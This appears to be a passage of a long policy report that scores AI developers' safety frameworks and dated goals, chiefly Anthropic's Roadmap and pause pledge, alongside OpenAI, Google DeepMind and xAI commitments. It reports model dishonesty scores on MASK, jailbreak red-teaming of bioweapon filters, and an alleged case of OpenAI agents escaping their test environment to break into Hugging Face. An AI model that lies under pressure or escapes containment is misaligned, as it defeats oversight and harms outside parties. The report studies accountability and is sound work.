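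Williams and Freund took a position between the two. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because of the greater chance of dangerous releases. Breaking the pledge openly would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while keeping it would have been a believable signal that the danger was real, because doing so was costly. They don't expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

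They became more positive after studying the new reports and goals, which they think make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing and why. They also note that the company didn't lower any protection already in place. They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. They are especially worried that rivals will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

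Both sides can cite Anthropic's declaration in November that the AI research threshold had been met. Karnofsky would predict such a declaration from a company that no longer has to stop when it makes one. The critics had feared this outcome, because the declaration required Anthropic to do much less than it would have under the old policy. The company told investors that it was "evaluating the implications".

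Anthropic did slow down somewhat. Besides delaying its next model by six weeks, it said in a blog post that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported. In the same post, its chief executive recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has therefore shown that it will accept some delay for the sake of caution without a pledge. But it chose the length of the delays itself, and outsiders had no earlier promise to compare them with.

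### xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its first risk management framework in February 2025 as a draft. The draft covered only future models that weren't yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The revision came out in August, about three months late.

The August version included numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false when given a motive to. Two readers could agree on whether xAI had met these limits, which is more than most frameworks offer. But a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would pass the second one. A comparison of the draft and final versions should therefore treat the limits as a gain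 in precision, not in ambition.

Google DeepMind mostly expanded its safety framework between version 2.0 in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. Version 3.0 added a danger threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended some safety reviews of models that could speed up AI research from public releases to large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026.

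OpenAI had made the opposite change on manipulation five months earlier. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. The April 2025 version removed that category and left the subject to other company rules, such as limits on political campaigning. OpenAI also cut its four risk levels to two and added its competitor clause.

Google DeepMind added a category similar to persuasion in 2025, the same year OpenAI removed its own. The evidence evidently allowed more than one conclusion about whether persuasion could cause severe harm. A recipient should therefore give more attention to OpenAI's own reasons for the removal than if every developer had ruled out severe harm, which would have made the change look like a response to shared evidence.

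OpenAI hasn't yet published the rewrite it announced in August 2026, so its changes can't be compared yet. The timing column can already be filled in, because the announcement came after the Hugging Face break-in and before the first Critical rating. OpenAI therefore had both an incident to learn from and a burdensome obligation that it could reconsider. The provisions to check first in the new version are the halt on development at the Critical level, the words "sufficiently minimize" and the competitor clause.

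### The Future of Life Institute's index

Few people have time to compare every developer's versions, so many will turn to the AI Safety Index published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies for the July 2026 edition, which found that four developers had weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

That finding fits Williams and Freund's worry that other developers would follow Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they did. OpenAI wrote its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. A count also doesn't distinguish a developer that deleted a promise from one that added a narrow exception.

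The institute is also a party to the dispute. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for a "reckless race" towards self-improving AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, lists that statement among its sources. An organisation that wants developers to pause has a strong reason to look hard for weakened pause pledges, and some reason to describe borderline cases as weakened. Anthropic, which calls its own edits minor, has the opposite incentive.

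Neither incentive matters much if readers can check the claim themselves. They can compare public versions of a document to see whether a sentence was removed, so the index is most useful as a list of places to look. Its grades depend more on what the institute chose to ask and how the reviewers weighed the answers.

### Learning or retreat

A framework that never changed would soon be out of date. Williams and Freund count it in Anthropic's favour that the company keeps revising, and several of its revisions made the policy stricter. The difficulty is that developers explain almost every weakening as a lesson learned. Some signs make that explanation more believable:

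- The developer names something it found out after writing the old version, and outsiders can check at least part of it.
- It makes the change well before the old rule would have cost it anything.
- It adds something that protects against the same danger as the provision it removed.
- It states plainly what it has removed, without leaving readers to find out.

The table applies them to four of Anthropic's changes.

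| Change | Something new | Timing | Replacement | Openly stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months, 2024 | Yes: rushed tests were worse | Just after a missed deadline | Broader argument that a model is far from the thresholds | Yes |
| Next level not defined in advance, 2025 | Partly: thresholds don't come in groups | Under two months before the first ASL-3 release | Promise to reconsider all thresholds | Only in the change log |
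| Insiders excluded, 2025 | No new finding cited | Eight days before that release | None | Yes, as a "minor revision" |
| Pause pledge dropped, 2026 | Partly | Before Anthropic declared any threshold that would have forced a pause | Reports and dated goals | Yes, at length |

The first change looks mostly like learning. Complicated tests are hard to run against a deadline, so the reason for the change is plausible, and Anthropic reported its own failure. The insider exclusion looks most like retreat, although it was also the narrowest of the four changes.

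The pause pledge is hard to classify because Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping it and only some were new. Experience had taught the company that tests leave many cases unclear and that the pledge was distorting its risk assessments. But it can hardly have learned from experience that rivals might not pause, since the first version already allowed for reckless competitors and Anthropic says the situation it fears hasn't happened yet. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation weren't a recent discovery. The part of the change that rests on competition is close to a pure case of what economists call time inconsistency, because the promise was worth making in 2023, when it helped Anthropic win trust, but not worth keeping once it was likely to constrain the company.

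The replacement is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The pledge was supposed to stop the company from creating a danger, while the Risk Reports and dated goals that replaced it help outsiders to see that danger. They are still real additions, and no other developer had anything quite like them when version 3.0 came out.

The timing of a revision can also mislead readers about its cause. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, in The Indian Express, reports that version 3.0 came out on the same day that the US defence secretary gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But those limits belong to a different policy, and Karnofsky says he had been pressing for the rewrite for about a year. Close timing is a reason to ask for a better explanation of a revision, but it doesn't prove that outside pressure caused it.

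The other developers' changes are easier to judge. Google DeepMind's 2025 additions need no justification, since they increased the company's obligations. xAI's revision also committed it to more than its draft had, though it was late. OpenAI's competitor clause looks like a retreat in one respect, because OpenAI could have foreseen in 2023 that a rival might be careless. Its timing looks better, because OpenAI added the clause well over a year before it rated any model Critical.

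Comparing versions of a framework can't catch changes to promises that aren't in it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's latest voluntary measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". One of these measures is a 14-day wait. If Anthropic shortened the wait to seven days before writing it into its policy, comparing versions of the policy would not show the change.

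## Scoring dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's dated goals are also outside its policy, in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but the company publishes a record of changes to them. Anthropic (2026) had added twelve entries to the Roadmap's log by late November. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the original wording and date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, and usually how confident it was of success. From these two pages, an outsider can score what Anthropic has delivered so far.

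Anthropic gives two main reasons for publishing goals. First, many of the goals require departments with different managers to work together, and Anthropic says the work can also conflict with commercial priorities. It hopes a public date will act as a "forcing function" that gets the work done anyway, as it believes its earlier policy did for the ASL-3 protections. Second, it hopes other developers will copy the goals and publish their own.

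Anthropic keeps the goals revisable partly because its understanding of how to reduce risks may change. There is a good case for this, since a company would probably set only easy targets if every target were binding, and some of these goals are research problems that nobody could be sure of solving.

But a goal that exists mainly to motivate staff can be dropped while outsiders still want it. In May 2026, Anthropic decided not to set another dated goal on data retention because "other internal processes" would put enough pressure on the project. Those processes may be enough, but customers waiting for the new retention rules lost the only date they could have held the company to.

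### What happened to each goal

The table covers every goal in the archive and is the kind of reconciliation budget analysts use. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Dates are in 2026 unless another year is given.

| Goal | First wording and date | Changes and Anthropic's reasons | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research: start | Begin one to three projects by April 1 | None | Completed "by April 2nd", with two projects |
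| Security research: secure environment, Phase 1 | Inventory of components and early analysis of costs and timelines by May 15 | Moved on May 5 to September 30, to free resources for other security work | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security |
| Security research: provable inference | Prototype by September 30 | Renamed in October because the old name suggested too narrow an approach | Achieved |
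| Data retention | Internal report by April 1, then a new goal or a decision against one within six weeks | None | Report finished on March 29, decision against a new goal announced on May 5 |
| Policy roadmap | Ambitious proposals for managing AI risks globally by July 1 | None | Declared fulfilled on July 8 |
| Internal red-teaming | Match or beat all bug-bounty participants by January 1, 2027 | None | Completed on October 6 |
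| Claude's Constitution | Keep the public text current, check training data against it and assess models' alignment by October 1 | Deadline for updating the public text reworded on July 10, as a clarification | Retired on October 19 |

The security projects explore defences against the world's best-resourced attackers. In one, Anthropic set out to prototype working on isolated networks with matching physical security, and to learn how much this would reduce productivity. Phase 1 covered only the preparation for this work. Ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months, saying that the resources would do more for safety in "Leveling up across the board", its programme of many smaller security improvements. Since that programme isn't due until July 2027, outsiders can't yet check whether the postponement was worthwhile.

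By October, Anthropic had made an inventory of the controls it needed and built prototype environments to test how much they slowed its work, but it hadn't focused on physical security. Physical security was part of the full prototype, and Phase 1 required only an inventory and an analysis. Anthropic therefore did roughly what was due, and did more than that on prototypes. The goal is marked "Completed" in the archive's status line, so someone who reads only that line won't learn that physical security was left out.

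The project also seems to have changed Anthropic's mind about isolated networks, which a score based on dates does not count. In May, the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", and by the end of November it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reported.

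The other project was to sign a model's outputs so that staff can trace them to one set of weights, which would help them notice if an attacker had tampered with the model. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one harmless fault. However, the original goal was to sign outputs "reliably, provably". Anthropic has dropped "provable" from the name and does not claim that the prototype proves anything.

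Mistakes in the Roadmap can also mislead a scorer. The version that Anthropic (2026) had online in June gave the new Phase 1 deadline as September 15, although the company had set it for September 30. Anthropic corrected the date on July 29 and logged the correction. Anyone who had saved only the June page would have wrongly recorded a two-week delay.

Anthropic finished the data-retention report three days early, but the report is internal, so outsiders cannot verify this. The original text was inconsistent about the next step. Its opening paragraph said that Anthropic would set new goals based on the analysis, while the details allowed it to announce that it wouldn't. The details are the fairer standard because they are more specific, and Anthropic made its announcement within the six weeks they allowed.

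The Advanced AI Framework, which fulfilled the policy goal, came out on June 10, three weeks before the deadline, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The date in the log, July 8, is a week after the deadline, but it is only when Anthropic declared the goal fulfilled.

The framework's proposals are ambitious enough, since they would let the government block dangerous models and impose fines that rise with repeated violations. It is less clear that they would manage risks "globally", as the goal required, because Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework "primarily with the US federal government in mind". The rules would probably apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, but a US law would have less influence over developers in other countries.

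Anthropic's evidence on red-teaming is the most detailed. Between April 20 and September 11, the company ran bug bounties against the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then compared the results with those of its own automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of filter, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

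That is good evidence for a self-assessment, but it doesn't fully cover the original goal, which included chemical weapons. The published comparison mentions only biological ones. The system could also beat the best submission on each question without matching everything the participants found. If people found ten different jailbreaks for one question and the system found a single, slightly better one, the system would score higher, but engineers repairing the filters might learn more from the people's findings. Anthropic judges that its findings are more substantial overall and plans to publish a fuller account.

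### The Constitution goal

The Constitution goal had several parts, and the results were mixed. Anthropic reports that it kept the public text up to date. It also says that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

Two other parts fell short. Anthropic had promised a systematic process for checking a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution. It ran the process at first but did not continue to do so routinely, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching. It had also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are safe, partly by testing its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

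Anthropic gave a specific reason for dropping the data checks, which counts in its favour, and a later re-run also flagged nothing. But a check can find nothing either because the data is clean or because the check is poor at finding problems. Anthropic could tell these apart by planting a few bad examples and seeing whether the process caught them, but its update doesn't mention such a test.

Anthropic's stated confidence was a poor guide to which parts of its alignment assessments would go well. It had "high confidence" in the parts that didn't involve interpretability, which would include most of the red-teaming, and only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability work, but the interpretability work seems to have gone better. Anthropic also had moderate confidence in keeping the public text current and checking the training data, but kept up only the updates to the text.

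In July, Anthropic changed the deadline for updating the public text. It had originally planned to update the text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but the 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it changed the internal text in January and deployed the model in June, the public update would, on the plainest reading, be due in April under the first wording and in September under the second. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it allows a delay that the original wording appeared to rule out.

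After Anthropic retired the goal, the alignment part of the Roadmap had no dated goal, though Anthropic promised to keep updating the public text and to publish more of its thinking. Anthropic says in its policy that Roadmaps will describe "concrete plans" for alignment as well as for security, safeguards and policy. The policy's table of thresholds still lists alignment assessments with adversarial red-teaming among the things Anthropic will do once AI dramatically speeds up research, but Anthropic has retired the goal that described these assessments in detail.

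### Strict and lenient scores

A goal counts as met under a strict rule only if Anthropic did what it first wrote by the date it first gave. A lenient rule uses the last wording and date before Anthropic closed the goal.

Only goals whose original date has passed should count toward the score. By December 1, 2026, four goals had passed theirs, and they count as six items because the security research goal had three parts. The red-teaming goal is excluded, even though Anthropic has finished it, because its original date had not passed. A developer can announce a success early and leave a struggling goal open until its deadline, so counting early successes would inflate the score. If a developer drops a goal early, that goal should count once its original date arrives.

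| Item | First date | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start security research | April 1 | Met, perhaps a day late | Met, perhaps a day late |
| Phase 1 | May 15 | Missed by four and a half months | Met |
| Provable inference | September 30 | Met, if "provably" isn't essential | Met, with the same doubt |
| Data retention | April 1 | Met | Met |
| Policy roadmap | July 1 | Met, if mainly American proposals are enough | Met, with the same doubt |
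| Claude's Constitution | October 1 | Missed | Missed |
| Total | | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The Constitution goal fails under both rules because the July wording still included the data checks and thorough red-teaming. An even more forgiving rule would count only what is left in the Roadmap, which is arguably just the promise to keep the public text current, and Anthropic reports keeping that promise. But a developer could always score 100% under that rule by deleting whatever it hadn't done.

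The two rules disagree only about Phase 1. Choices about what to count make a larger difference:

| How the goals are counted | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Six items, as above | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Four goals, each met only if every part is | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Constitution goal split into four parts, two of them met | 6 of 9 (67%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Constitution goal left out because Anthropic retired it | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
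| Red-teaming included before its date | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| All three doubtful items counted as missed | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Someone who wanted to praise or attack Anthropic could therefore defend any figure from 17% to 100% with a stated rule. Neither extreme is reasonable, because the lowest score counts a possible delay of one day the same as one of four and a half months, and the highest ignores the goal with the largest shortfall. Four out of six is the better figure for anyone who had planned around the original dates, and five out of six for someone who cares only whether the work was done by the autumn. Any total should be published with the verdict on each item.

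### Self-grading and redactions

Every verdict on whether a goal was met depends heavily on Anthropic's own account. The policy requires the company's Risk Reports to cover missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, but Anthropic writes those reports too. About once a year, it must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm whether Anthropic posted its updates but, under the policy, won't focus on "substantive outcomes", such as whether the red-teaming system beat the bug-bounty participants.

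Outsiders have sometimes had more access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to change the report, and it recommended the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. The same approach would work for the Roadmap, with an outside reviewer checking the red-teaming results or the data-retention report against the goal's original wording.

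Anthropic does admit some failings voluntarily. Nobody outside the company would have known that it had stopped the data checks or done less red-teaming than it intended. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026), who had been sceptical of the company's risk reports, found that the August one disclosed a lot that Anthropic could have kept to itself. He added the condition that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

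Readers can't easily test that condition. For the August report, Anthropic asked one of its own models to check a section against internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model called the section candid and largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents. Anthropic published the objection. Its chief executive has conceded of such documents generally that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

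Redactions make scoring harder because an outsider may not know how many goals the Roadmap contains. Anthropic's promise to disclose every redaction covers Risk Reports but not the Roadmap. If two redacted goals had also come due and Anthropic had missed both, the strict score would drop from four out of six to four out of eight. All full-time employees can see the unredacted Roadmap, so they can calculate a more accurate score than outsiders can.

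### Easy goals and a small sample

Anthropic both sets and grades the goals, and it wants them to be "ambitious, yet achievable". It was "highly confident" of two of the six items, writing the data-retention report and starting the security projects, which together make up half of the strict successes. In the Constitution goal, it described its practices on alignment assessments as "already fairly similar" to what it was promising. Given its interest in regulation, Anthropic might also have published a policy framework without a goal to do so. Meeting targets like these shows that Anthropic can carry out its plans, but it is much weaker evidence that publishing the targets changed what the company did.

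Six items are also a small sample. A developer with an even chance of meeting each one would meet at least four about a third of the time (22 of the 64 possible combinations). That calculation assumes the items are independent, but three of them belong to the same security programme, and Anthropic moved resources between that programme and other work. The effective sample is therefore smaller than six, and a forecast of Anthropic's future delivery shouldn't rely heavily on it.

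### Goals still open

On December 1, 2026, these goals had not yet reached their dates:

- December 15, 2026: publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with unusually deep access.
- January 1, 2027: build a system that can investigate misuse of Anthropic's models with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.
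- January 1, 2027: move toward an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all critical AI development work and AI systems searching them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models.
- January 15, 2027: publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development, or explain why not.
- July 1, 2027: complete a "strong majority" of the improvements in the general security programme.

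The two policy goals may be the easiest to score too generously. On November 30, Amodei published an outline for legislation that covers both embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that, besides the wait of 60 to 90 days, it proposes evaluators with "employee-like access". Anthropic may decide that the outline counts, just as it later counted the June framework. A scorer should then check it against the wording of the December goal, which calls for a proposal on how governments can support evaluators, including who pays them and how they stay independent. The January goal can be met without a proposal, so Anthropic would miss it only by publishing nothing.

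The security goal is harder to score. In October, Anthropic added datacentre security and platform security to the programme, which made it more ambitious but also changed the total against which a "strong majority" is measured. Amodei has since said that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, but that figure doesn't show how many of the listed improvements are complete.

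The "eyes on everything" monitoring goal may matter most, because Anthropic planned it for a time when AI could automate or dramatically speed up research. In the Roadmap, the company called that plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have finished most of its goals by then. When Anthropic declared in November that its AI research threshold had been met, the monitoring goal was not due for another seven weeks. The company had retired its only dated alignment goal three weeks before the declaration.

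## Checking promises against conduct across developers

Anthropic keeps a public log of its dated goals, so an outsider can at least start from the company's own account. Most promises by AI developers have no such log. To check one of those promises, an outsider has to work out what evidence there would be if the developer had kept it, and then look for that evidence.

### Turning a promise into a checkable event

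The seven entries for coding a sentence establish what the developer promised. Checking its conduct also requires a place and a day.

1. Take the wording that was in force when the promise fell due, and note what made it fall due.
2. Write down what the public should be able to see if the developer kept it, such as a document, a test score or a delayed release.
3. Name the place where this should appear. For a new model, that is usually the system card.
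4. Set the last day on which it would still be on time. If the text gives no date, the day of the model's release is usually fairest, because people start relying on the model then.
5. Look on that day, save what is there, and ask the developer about anything missing.
6. Record one of four verdicts.

The verdicts are:

- Kept: the promise fell due, and the evidence appeared on time.
- Broken: the promise fell due, and either the evidence shows that the developer did something else or a document it promised to publish is missing.
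- Not yet tested: the trigger or date hasn't arrived.
- Impossible to tell: the promise fell due, or may have, but a developer that kept it would look the same from outside as one that broke it.

It is worth doing the second step before searching, because people who search first tend to accept whatever turns up.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 offers a good test of whether conduct matches promises. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI says in the framework that it will assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a tier from one to three for each risk. If it did so, each model's system card would list four tiers on release day. OpenAI has since released a preview and a full version of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6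 Astra, and none of the three system cards gave a tier. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' promises, counts this as three breaches.

OpenAI broke its promise if it promised to publish the tiers. If it promised only to assign them, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise, because it may have assigned them privately. The next question is whether anyone at OpenAI ever assigned the tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with California's law, but that doesn't settle the question.

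Other material in the system cards can't fill the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about fifty pages on the model's alignment and on how well people can monitor it. Both subjects bear on loss of control, but a reader can't determine OpenAI's own tier from the test results.

### The White House commitments

The largest check of this kind covers promises that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original text. They scored each company using only what it had published itself by the end of 2024.

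Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would be enough.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

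| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

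The companies' lowest average score is for protecting model weights, which matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give this average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The averages differ because Palantir scores 0% in their text and 100% in their tables. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored 0%.

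The researchers gave points only for public evidence, in effect counting a commitment as broken when outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been kept. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing would get the same zero as one with no security, so the scores don't show that ten companies left their weights unguarded. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of a company's defences could help thieves.

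Wang and colleagues defend scoring only what companies publish because it lets each company control its own score. They also argue that some disclosure must be possible, since each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme to deal with insider threats, which gives a thief little help in getting round it. This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but 17% is still not an estimate of how well they protect their weights.

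The 92% at the top of the table has the opposite fault, because here the study counts a commitment that has not yet been tested as kept. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and many of them got full marks because the commitment didn't apply to them. Such a company could get four of the 30 points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

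Like a delivery ratio, the score doesn't account for what companies would have done anyway. All sixteen reported what their models can do, but companies also do this to sell their models. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on their progress six months after making a promise, partly to show whether the promise changed what they did.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. But its members are also among the largest AI companies and may publish more about everything they do.

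### The Seoul deadline

The promise made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 is easier to check because it had a deadline. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

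In early 2025, METR listed ten of the sixteen original signatories as having published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing that METR counted. The total is therefore nine without xAI's draft, ten with it, and twelve if IBM's and Samsung's documents also count.

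Four more companies signed later, and only one of them, Magic, had a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added names to the list as late as February 7, 2025, a few days before the French summit. It seems fairer to hold only the original sixteen to the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test by checking whether each company had done everything it promised in Seoul. It found that most had not, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. A scorer should therefore record whether a company published a framework separately from whether it kept its Seoul promise.

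The deadline seems to have changed what companies did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025 in the *International AI Safety Report*, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. So probably no more than five companies had one at the start of 2025, but METR's early list already has eleven. About half of the frameworks appeared within weeks of the summit. Some of these companies might have published one later anyway, but it is hard to explain so many appearing at once without the deadline.

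### Missed deadlines and disputed promises

The table lists nine cases, each involving one company. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which exists to find breaches, so the companies' replies deserve as much attention as the accusations.

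| Promise | What happened | Developer's reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its computing power for alignment research | The team reportedly got far less, and OpenAI dissolved it in 2024 | "We have a lot more to do" | Impossible to tell, but probably broken |
| Anthropic, 2023: tests every three months | One round finished three days late | Anthropic disclosed it and saw no meaningful added danger | Broken, narrowly |
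| xAI, February 2025: final framework within three months | Published in August | None reported | Broken |
| Google, 2023: public reports on new models | Report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after its March 2025 release | The release was experimental | Broken, if experimental releases count |
| OpenAI, 2023: the same promise | No system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 | It wasn't a frontier model | Depends on what "frontier" means |
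| xAI, August 2025: no release of a model that is dishonest half the time or more on MASK | Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply to a coding model | Broken, on a plain reading |
| OpenAI, 2025: safeguards against misalignment for models rated High for cyberattacks | GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026 with measures that might not meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous | Broken, on its critics' reading |
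| Google, 2025: new tests after a large gain in performance | Google published none with its February 2026 update to Deep Think | The old tests applied, and Google had also run new ones | Impossible to tell |
| OpenAI, May 2026: a risk tier for each new model in four areas | No tiers in three system cards | It was confident that it complied | Broken, if OpenAI had to publish them |

In five of the nine cases, the developer answered that its promise didn't cover the model. Google called one release experimental and said another ran on a model it had already tested. OpenAI said one model wasn't at the frontier and another lacked the autonomy that would trigger the safeguards. xAI said its model was for coding. Anyone about to rely on a promise should therefore ask the developer which releases it covers.

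OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. Whether the promise covered GPT-4.1 depends on what "current" meant. If it meant July 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably covered. If it meant the day of each release, the threshold rises as better models come out, and a developer needn't report on any model that falls short of the best.

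OpenAI's computing pledge was also narrower than many people remember. In July 2023, the company formed a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured "to date", spread over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that month and 1,000 four years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the later total. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise while devoting a small and shrinking share of its computing power to this research.

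Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's criticism by saying that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI has published neither its total computing power nor the amount the team used, so outsiders can't calculate the share. The company still has until July 2027 to keep its promise, but it has no team left to give the computing power to, and a breach is far more likely.

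The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about when OpenAI's framework requires a safeguard. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks, and critics read the framework as requiring protection at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the requirement applied only to models that can also work on their own for long periods, and said that it had no robust way to measure this ability. On that reading, the safeguard depends on a finding that OpenAI can't reliably make, so it might never be required. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

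Google's case is less clear. The updated Deep Think, a mode in which its model reasons for longer, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", and this increase seems clearly to qualify. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model. Asked again, Google said that it had run additional tests and that the model was safe to launch.

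The second answer, if true, would keep a promise to test, but Google published nothing with the launch that would let anyone confirm it. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is plausible but unproven, because more reasoning time can also raise a model's scores.

xAI's breach is the easiest to see because the company had committed itself to a number. It released Grok Code Fast 1 one week after publishing the limit. The reply that the limit wasn't meant for coding models is weak, since such models often act with little supervision, and a dishonest one could do more damage there than in a chat window. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

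The most serious accusation so far concerns OpenAI's promises as a whole. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, while it assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

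OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and points to the detailed reports it has published since July. Bonta's claims are still allegations, so for now the verdict is "impossible to tell", though a court can demand internal records that outside scorers don't have access to.

### When developers held back

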